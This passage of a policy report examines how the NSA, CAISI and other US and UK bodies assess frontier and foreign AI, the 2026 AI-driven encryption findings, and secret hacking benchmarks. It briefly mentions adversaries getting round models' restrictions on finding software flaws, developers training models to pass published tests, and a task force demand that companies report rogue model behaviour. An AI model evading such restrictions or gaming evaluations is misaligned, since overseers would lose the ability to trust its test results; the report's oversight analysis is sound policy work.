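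Outsiders could at least compare Warner's claim with other tests of Mythos. If he had been repeating a secret briefing about an unreleased Chinese model, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

### Why agencies guard their sources

If a foreign government identifies an informant, the agency loses every later warning that person would have given. Imagine that the engineer could supply ten useful warnings over the next few years, and that sharing each one widely carries a 10% risk of exposure. The agency can then expect to deliver only about 6.5 of the ten before the source is lost:

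1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

There is also a 65% chance that the engineer is exposed, and perhaps imprisoned or killed. Others considering talking may then decide against it. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012, which crippled the agency's spying there for years. Investigators suspected a traitor or a breach of the CIA's communications, not a leak by a regulator, but the case shows how much an agency can lose and how long it can take to recover.

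A regulator can expose a source just by acting on intelligence. If Commerce blocks a shell company the week after its owner described a purchase to three colleagues, those colleagues become suspects. The rule that recipients must ask before they act is therefore well founded. Technical methods can be just as fragile, because a laboratory that learns someone is reading its messages can change its encryption the same day. Foreign partners may also stop sharing intelligence if Washington passes on what they gave in confidence.

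The calculation above counts only the number of warnings delivered. Ten warnings that reach a few senior officials may prevent less harm than six that also reach the people who defend banks and hospitals. An agency that never shares warnings more widely protects its source but may waste much of the intelligence that the source risks their life to provide.

### How much is secret without good reason

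Agencies also restrict a lot of material unnecessarily. In a 2006 internal article, published by The Intercept in 2018 as *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels*, an NSA manager wrote that the number of reports marked ORCON "continues to be excessive" and that the marking often broke the rules. After the manager's colleagues worked with counterterrorism analysts to use the marking less, their reporting outside ORCON channels rose by 75%.

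The manager was describing a success of the NSA's own reporting staff and did not say how many reports the percentage was based on. The push for sharing also came when agencies were under unusual pressure after the attacks of September 2001. Even so, the criticism comes from an insider, in a document never meant for the public, which makes it more convincing than most complaints about secrecy.

Other figures on over-classification are rougher. At a House hearing in 2004, the Pentagon official Carol Haave guessed that about half of classified information was over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. A government appeals panel has released more text in about three-quarters of the documents it has reviewed since 1996. But people mostly appeal when they think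 an agency wrongly withheld a document, and many of these documents are decades old, so the panel's record can't be used to estimate the error rate for all secrets.

None of these figures is about AI. The ORCON guidance requires agencies to report each year on their use of the marking and to count the requests they approve and refuse. Counts covering only reports on foreign AI would be much better evidence than guesses from 2004.

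Even if half of all classified documents are over-classified, the engineer's report is surely classified for good reason. Regulators have a stronger claim to material that exposes nobody, such as an analyst's estimate of how many chips a laboratory has, based on published sales, although officials can classify that too.

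## Agencies that use the technology they assess

An agency that assesses foreign AI may also want powerful AI for itself. A model that finds software flaws can help the NSA get into a foreign ministry's network, and one that is good at mathematics may help it decrypt the ministry's messages. A civilian regulator gains nothing from this spying and usually wants companies to fix the flaws and restrict the risky models, even if an intelligence agency would like to use them first.

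### The NSA's two missions

The NSA (2026) describes its field as cryptology, covering both foreign signals intelligence (intercepting and decoding other countries' messages) and cybersecurity. For much of the Cold War the two jobs rarely conflicted, because the Soviet and US armies each used their own country's cipher machines.

Today the United States and its rivals rely on much of the same software and encryption. A flaw that lets the NSA into a Chinese laboratory's network may well exist in American hospitals' systems too.

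If an NSA team finds such a flaw, its interception staff will want to keep it secret, because they lose their access once the software's maker issues a fix. Its protection staff will want to tell the maker before another country finds it. Officials from several departments settle such cases through a formal process, and their decision depends heavily on how soon somebody else is likely to find the flaw. A 2% chance of discovery each month amounts to about 22% over a year, and a 10% monthly chance to about 72%.

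AI models that search for software flaws raise the chance that someone else will find a flaw an agency is keeping secret, which makes any one flaw less worth keeping. They also find new flaws for the agency, so it loses less by disclosing one.

The NSA has kept some software flaws secret for its own use and reported others to the vendor. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, until hackers stole and published its tool for exploiting it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, even though Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier. In January 2020 the NSA reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and took public credit.

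The table shows what each side would probably want in four hypothetical cases.

| Discovery | NSA interception staff | NSA protection staff | Civilian regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a router sold only in China | Keep it | Little reason to object | Usually has no say |
| A flaw in Windows | Keep it until someone else finds it | Tell Microsoft | Tell Microsoft, then the public |
| A weakness in encryption that everyone uses | Keep it, and store messages to decode later | Replace the encryption, secret systems first | Name the weak method so that everyone can replace it |
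| A foreign company's secret hacking model | Copy it and use it | Warn the defenders of important networks | Test it and publish the results |

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's protection work to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its interception and protection directorates in 2016, then created a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. The main argument for keeping both jobs in one agency is that people who break codes know best which codes are weak.

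### Intelligence agencies as customers

AI companies already sell to the agencies. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers who handle classified material. A month later the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

By April 2026 the NSA was also using Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in software and networks, according to Cryptorank's *NSA Spies Exploit Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite Pentagon’s Explosive Feud* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. Only about 40 organisations had access to the model at the time. The NSA was using it even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let customers use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

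The same search for vulnerabilities can help an agency repair an American network or prepare to break into a foreign one. At least some of the work with Mythos was defensive, such as the tests on the US government's own systems. No public evidence shows whether the NSA has also used it against foreign networks.

The White House wants national security agencies to make more use of the technology they assess. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that made foreign AI a collection priority, is mainly about adopting AI quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum tells these agencies to arrange with AI companies to give their staff wide access to the best frontier models. The systems they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law.

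The NSA's AI security office, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, handles the agency's part in NSPM-11's security partnerships with AI companies. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the office's purpose as promoting the secure "development, integration, and adoption" of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The office is therefore supposed to make AI safer and increase its use. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models.

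Using the models should make an agency better at judging them. An analyst who works with a frontier model every day will have a better sense of what a Chinese rival might do with one than an analyst who has only read test scores.

An agency that relies on a model could lose a useful tool if a regulator restricts it, so the agency may be slower to report a dangerous ability in its own supplier's model than in a Chinese one. It also has a reason to keep test results secret, because foreign targets could learn what to repair if it disclosed that a model is good at finding a certain kind of flaw. No public case shows the NSA holding back a warning for these reasons. The dispute over encryption in late 2026 is the best available evidence of how the NSA handles this conflict of interest.

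### What the companies found

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key. This relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. RSA, a widely used system, is safe only as long as nobody can quickly find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has been publishing "post-quantum" standards, based on other mathematics, since 2024.

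AI might instead find a shortcut that works on ordinary computers. Cryptographers call a system "broken" when someone finds a faster attack than the best one known, even one that nobody could carry out. The best known attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If AI found one that took 2¹¹⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to complete the attack. The same machine could complete an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps in two weeks.

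VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the first private conversations took place in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

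The Trump administration asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, say that Anthropic has held back since October and that Google's cryptography research came to a near standstill in November. The story also lists OpenAI among the companies that paused. VandeHei is less sure that all the companies paused.

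### Would a pause stop China?

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. A pause reduces this risk, because a spy can't steal a result that nobody has produced, but it does less to protect the models. If a company could break encryption with its model and enough compute, a thief who copied the model could try the same thing. The thief would need a great many chips, though, while a finished proof might be short enough to send by email.

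A pause also achieves little if Chinese researchers are about to find the weaknesses themselves. A source in the Reuters story said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. This comparison overstates the setback, because Anthropic stopped one line of research but kept working on new models. UK AISI's cyber tests also put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, and neither estimate of the gap measures skill at research mathematics.

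The NSA may know more, perhaps from intercepted messages about Chinese work on the same problems. If so, the case for the pause depends on an assessment of foreign AI that almost nobody outside the government can read.

### A warning without the details

On 30 November Anthropic published research showing that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers had concluded the attack needed far more computing power than existing attacks that were already impractical. This research was separate from the secret findings, though many people confused the two.

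Two days later the NSA told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decode later. It also warned that some equipment has encryption built in so deeply that owners may have to replace it.

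In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the move to new encryption. A mathematician who studies cryptography said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

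None of these statements named the weak encryption. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected outsiders' guesses. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warning.

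Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply. Soghoian worries most that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and cause outages. Naming the weak method would let them start with the systems most at risk, but it would also show attackers where to look. Defenders can often install a software fix within days, whereas replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years and doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. Even a regulator that normally favours disclosure might therefore keep some details of a mathematical attack secret for a while.

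NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement on 3 December in which it said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier deadline for retiring the old ones. Soghoian complains that NIST named no methods, did not appear to address the secret findings, and did not link to the statement from its home page. He thinks the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, gave the public more useful technical information than NIST.

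On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the government. The companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses. The companies were consulting the government closely on what to disclose when they wrote this, so the endorsement probably reflects a real disagreement about the pause.

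A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically controlled exports of American encryption.

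The NSA told Lotz on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). It said foreign intelligence services were targeting AI companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies to defend against them while "advancing research that improves national security".

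But the NSA did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The denial and the reports could both be true if a small team is continuing the research with the NSA while most of the companies' cryptographers have stopped. The agency could then say that the work is advancing.

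### The case for leaving it to the NSA

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He compares its hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime", but considers the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended the government's right to decide who may see such research, and called codebreaking a "huge national security issue".

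The NSA's warning is the best evidence that it was trying to protect people, because an agency that only wanted to read foreign messages would not urge everyone to stop using weak encryption. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

The NSA has used secret knowledge to strengthen encryption before. In the 1970s it helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected that unexplained numbers in the design concealed a back door. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers published a powerful new attack on such systems, and the numbers turned out to protect the standard well against it. IBM's designers had known about the attack in 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA.

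### A codebreaker as regulator

NIST, the US standards agency, has good reason to want its own experts to examine whatever the NSA tells it about encryption. The NSA persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough for the Data Encryption Standard, but in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found one in less than three days. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had designed. Researchers soon noticed that its designer could have built in a back door, and NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had done so.

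The NSA also lost less from the December warning than it seems. At least two companies knew about the weaknesses, so the agency could not have counted on keeping them to itself. Foreign targets may take years to change their encryption, and anything the NSA has already recorded stays vulnerable. Its 2009 rules, leaked in 2013, let it keep encrypted messages for as long as they were useful for codebreaking.

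Soghoian, a privacy researcher who used to work for the American Civil Liberties Union, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which the companies say have always existed. If it did, it may have left the public exposed for years. Soghoian offers no evidence that the agency knew, and only people with access to its secrets can answer the question.

The proposed rules are harder to defend than the warning. Giving the NSA a first look would let it use a new attack before anyone else learned of it. Requiring clearances would shut out many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies. One of the Reuters sources said some non-American cryptographers might even lose access to their own work. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts think research controls would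 harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding controls, but the independent experts have less to gain.

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans cannot. The US government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, partly because programmers abroad could write their own. Frontier models need far more money and chips than encryption software did, so controls on them might last longer. But if Chinese models are only months behind, those controls would probably not last for years.

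The evidence suggests that the NSA issued the warning mainly to protect people. The case for letting the agency control the research is much weaker, because the NSA would gain from the findings and has published no legal basis, end date or means of appeal for the pauses. The companies also told CAISI, a civilian body, about the problem, but nothing public shows that CAISI had any say in the response.

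If the NSA's aim is protection, it would lose little by letting cleared cryptographers at NIST see each finding on the same day and setting an expiry date for every pause. If it refused both, there would be more reason to suspect it wanted the findings for its own codebreaking.

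## How the United States divides AI testing between the NSA and civilian bodies

Until 2026 CAISI, a small civilian centre, did most of the US government's public testing of AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA the larger role. The order deals mainly with American models, but the agency that tests them is also best placed to judge how Chinese models compare, and can decide whether to share its findings.

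### From the May draft to the June order

President Biden's 2023 AI order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. NIST also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

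The administration began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In early May, according to Reuters' *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026), officials were discussing a working group of technology executives and civil servants to consider ways to oversee new models. A later draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump held the draft back because he thought it would stifle innovation.

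*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, attributes part of that delay to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials shortened the review to 30 days.

Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", as quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Some tasks in Trump's order are similar to those in Biden's, but Biden had developers report to a civilian department, whereas Trump gave an intelligence agency the central role.

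### Who does what under the order

The table follows the order's text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Task | In charge | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Write the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House chief of staff, White House science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) |
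| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA director, others from the Department of War |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Same as for the benchmark |
| Choose partners for early access | Developers together with the government | Not specified |

The process starts with the benchmark, a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

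The Commerce Department has a say on the benchmark but is not on the list of those the NSA's director must consult about what is covered. The order does not mention CAISI, which could still take part through NIST, its parent body, or under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies.

The wording leaves some doubt about the NSA director's power. Three agencies are to "determine the threshold", but the director then makes "such a determination". This could mean that the director sets the threshold, rules on each model, or, most likely, does both. In any case, the NSA makes the final decision on which models are covered.

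Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no date for general release, so the public may have to wait longer.

It also doesn't explain what happens if the testers need more time or disagree with the developer. The Brennan Center thinks a developer could apparently go ahead anyway, but would know it might face legal and financial trouble.

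The final clause of the section on testing says that the section does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves the powers that other laws give to departments, including Commerce's power over exports.

Early critics mostly said that the order did too little or put the wrong people in charge. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questioned why Treasury should run the clearinghouse while the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise were only consulted. The Congressional Research Service added that the order provided no new money, and that Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

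### Two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off until the end of June. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries might get round the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

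The NSA's benchmark was not due for another seven weeks, so the bureau was probably not relying on it. A rival's tip is a weak basis for such a drastic step unless someone in government checked it, and the public doesn't know whether anyone did.

The episode also suggests that civilian agencies have not lost all their power over AI to intelligence agencies. The NSA can measure a model's hacking ability, but no published law lets it take a model off the market. The Commerce Department has legal power over exports, though Trump's order gave it only an advisory role in the testing.

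Next, on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the two cases together amount to licensing. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about the company's motives, though a reasonable one. Altman's message shows that OpenAI gave way reluctantly, before the voluntary framework existed.

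### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

Companies that take part presumably know the terms, but outsiders do not know how high the threshold is, how the government chooses trusted partners, whether a developer can appeal, or which companies are taking part. At the end of August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies in the programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

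The aim is this broad for a practical reason. The NSA can't know whether a model is above the threshold without testing it, so it has to see some models that turn out to be below it. But an agency with access to every American model would learn far more about the industry than it needs in order to find the few dangerous ones.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. He also says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he names none of them, so the total may include the three already known from June. A rejection would go further than a delay, because the framework is supposed to be voluntary. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) covers the agency's denial two days later, but the denial responded to reports about encryption research and doesn't settle whether the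 agency has held up any models.

### CAISI loses its directors and stops publishing

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired that person within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

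CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That is unusual for a company whose products CAISI tests, but OpenAI may prefer a civilian tester with published methods to the treatment it got in June.

CAISI also stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed after issuing its assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on 23 July. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. CAISI had gone three months or more without a report before, so these questions are better evidence of a change than the length of the gap. Some of CAISI's public work continues, since NIST is still taking comments on its draft guidance about uplift.

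The halt has no public explanation. CAISI may have lacked staff and leadership, or officials may have told it to stop. It may also have moved its work into the secret framework, in which Reuters says it has a role. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had also been asked to report informally to an office in the White House. This is probably the change The Information described in October, when it reported that three senior CAISI officials would move there.

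The Information's sources disagreed about the reason. A senior Commerce official told the site that about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI. A White House official blamed problems in coordinating with Commerce. Each account suits the side it came from, but in both, the White House became involved before the NSA took on its new role or at the same time.

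Kratsios and Cairncross are also among the people the NSA's director must consult about covered models. If CAISI's evaluators report to them, the evaluators' findings could reach the NSA by a route that the order did not give Commerce. Some people quoted by the Associated Press expect the change to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The centre could gain influence inside government and still lose the freedom to publish.

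### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. The name follows an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI and the NSA's AI office were renamed for the same reason.

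Clayton reports on this work to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members of the task force: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None is from the Commerce Department, though the list may not be complete. The task force is also meant to hear from consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers.

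VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced Trump's choice, because Clayton oversees the agency. Another possible explanation is that Clayton has more experience of civilian regulation than most intelligence chiefs, since he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of US financial markets, from 2017 to 2020.

The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter by 15 October. If the 120 days began on that date, the report is due around 12 February 2027.

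One of the task force's first acts was to tell AI companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour by their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Less than three weeks earlier, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found that Clayton was getting mostly good reviews in Washington and that the task force was concentrating on what it could do under existing law.

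Clayton also spoke publicly on 5 December, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced the weaknesses they had found in encryption. He called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" to commercial leadership and national security. It is hard to tell from his remarks whether he was speaking as head of the task force or as head of the intelligence community.

That overlap could cause problems for assessments of foreign AI. Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence must make foreign AI a collection priority. Clayton therefore oversees the analysts who estimate how close China is to the United States in AI, and also coordinates the domestic policy that those estimates may be used to justify. If he recommends lighter rules so that American companies can stay ahead, an estimate that China is far behind would weaken his case. No public evidence suggests that he has pressed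 analysts to change their estimates.

The White House has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside advisory group, to study AI's risks. The council's members don't run an intelligence agency, so their report could be a useful check on the task force's.

### The case for giving the NSA the lead

Testing a model's hacking ability requires people who know how to break into well-defended networks, and the NSA employs many of them. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. CAISI would struggle to hire a comparable team on $10 million a year, especially when competing with the salaries AI companies offer.

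CISA, the civilian agency that protects government networks, has also been weakened. The Brennan Center reports that the administration cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The NSA avoided most of the cuts but lost some of its leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

These figures support giving the work to the NSA for now, but they don't show that civilians couldn't do it. The administration that relies on the NSA's skill also reduced CISA's. The NSA's advantage is in cyber, which is a poor reason to put it in charge of other tests, such as those for biological weapons.

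Speed is another advantage. The government cleared GPT-5.6 twelve days after its limited release, less than half the time the order allows for testing. A regulator that had to publish a proposal and answer comments could have taken a year, and by then the company would have replaced the model.

Some of the tests also have to stay secret. A realistic hacking test may use a flaw that nobody has fixed, or a method that the NSA uses against foreign networks. If the agency published the test, attackers could copy it and developers could train their models to pass it. Parts of the results have to stay secret too, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could show a criminal what to ask it for. Car safety regulators can publish every crash test because the data won't help anyone cause a crash.

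CAISI never released its PortBench tasks but did publish how DeepSeek's model scored on them, which shows that a tester can keep its tasks secret and still report results. The NSA could object that publishing scores from its own tests would reveal too much about American methods. That might be true of a breakdown by type of flaw, but it seems less likely for a single overall score.

### A threshold that outsiders can't check

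The order lets the NSA's director both set a standard and decide who meets it. The director may be well qualified, but has a stake in the outcome because the agency uses these models itself. The director's advisers on the question all work for the executive branch.

It matters whether anyone can check the tests, because a model can be covered by luck if the benchmark has too few tasks. Suppose a model is covered if it solves at least half of the tasks, and a particular model has a 45% chance of solving each one. It should fall below the threshold, but with 40 independent tasks it would still solve at least 20 about 32% of the time. With 400 tasks, it would reach the threshold less than 3% of the time.

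These numbers are invented, because the size of the real benchmark is secret. A developer that receives only the verdict can't tell whether its model was far above the threshold or exceeded it by chance. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because a model that should be covered could be released straight to the public. Repeat tests would catch many of these errors, and the NSA may well run them, but outsiders can't find out whether it does.

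The Center for American Progress worries more about deliberate abuse. It imagines a president who makes one political party but not the other a trusted partner before an election, or who delays a model to help a competitor in which his family has invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened. It also accepts that restricting Anthropic's models in June may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

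The government's record with Anthropic gives these worries some weight. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had abused its power when it labelled the company a supply chain risk. Commerce acted against the company a few months later, though allies of the administration deny that the two actions were connected. If the government had published a threshold, it could have answered the suspicion by showing that Fable 5 exceeded that threshold. Because it did not, supporters of the company and of the administration can argue about little except motives.

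Keeping the test tasks secret is easier to defend than keeping the rules secret. Publishing how long a review lasts, who chooses the trusted partners and how a developer can appeal would not help anyone attack a hospital. The refusal to publish these rules suggests that the administration wants to stay free to decide case by case, though it may also want to avoid admitting that its voluntary system has become stricter than promised.

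### What the public will know about foreign models

The NSA can also run the classified benchmark on foreign models. It can download a Chinese open-weight model and give it the same tests as an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, a comparison that CAISI has seldom been able to publish. The US government may therefore learn more about foreign AI than it did before June, but the public may learn less, because the order provides for sharing assessments only with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

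The framework's other tools hardly work on foreign models. A Chinese company has no reason to give the NSA a model 30 days early, and nobody can restrict a model to trusted partners once its weights are online. If a foreign open-weight model exceeds the threshold, the most useful thing the government can do is warn the people who defend networks. The order doesn't require such a warning, although the Treasury's clearinghouse could help distribute fixes for the flaws the model can exploit.

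CAISI's reports on Chinese models gave readers enough detail to question its conclusions. The public got much less detail in November, when the House Homeland Security Committee passed on NIST's view that Zhipu's model was the best open-weight model at hacking. If CAISI tested the model and published no report, outsiders know its rank but not the size of its lead or which tests the ranking was based on.

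UK AISI can fill part of the gap, and so can companies and non-profits that test models. But measuring how many months a model lags requires comparing it with American models. The export order in June cut off UK AISI's access to two of the best, and American officials could do so again.

The loss would also make it harder to hold intelligence agencies to account. Until now, if officials told Congress that China was three months behind, legislators could compare that claim with CAISI's figures. It would be harder, too, to check publicly how accurate analysts' forecasts about Chinese models were.

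## How Britain, the European Union and China divide the work

British ministers have left the testing of frontier models to civilians, whereas the US government has given the NSA the larger role. The British testers still work closely with the intelligence agencies.

### Britain's testers and GCHQ

The AI Security Institute belonged to Britain's science department until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office has long housed the Joint Intelligence Organisation, whose analysts use reports from all the intelligence agencies to write assessments for ministers. The same reorganisation moved security vetting into a new agency under the Cabinet Office. The Institute's testers, intelligence analysts and vetting officers now belong to the same part of government, which should make it easier for them to share information.

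The Institute's main partner among the agencies is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises companies and public bodies on cyber defence. The NCSC joined the Five Eyes warning in June. GCHQ, the NCSC and the Institute are also partners in a research laboratory on AI and national security, which started with £8 million of public money, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024).

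Staff move between the intelligence agencies and civilian AI bodies. When Adam Beaumont left GCHQ to run the Institute, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the Institute's ties with the agencies (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). According to his official biography, *Interim Director*, he had studied AI threats and sped up the intelligence community's own use of AI. Henry de Zoete, who had advised an earlier prime minister on AI, and Nate Burnikell now direct the Institute.

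Security clearances limit what staff at the AI Security Institute can read. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and not every job needs vetting. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, which people normally need for regular access to Top Secret material, usually requires ten years. An engineer who moved to Britain last year could therefore run hacking tests on a Chinese model but probably couldn't read an intercepted message about its successor. A cleared colleague could still ask the engineer to test for a particular skill without explaining why.

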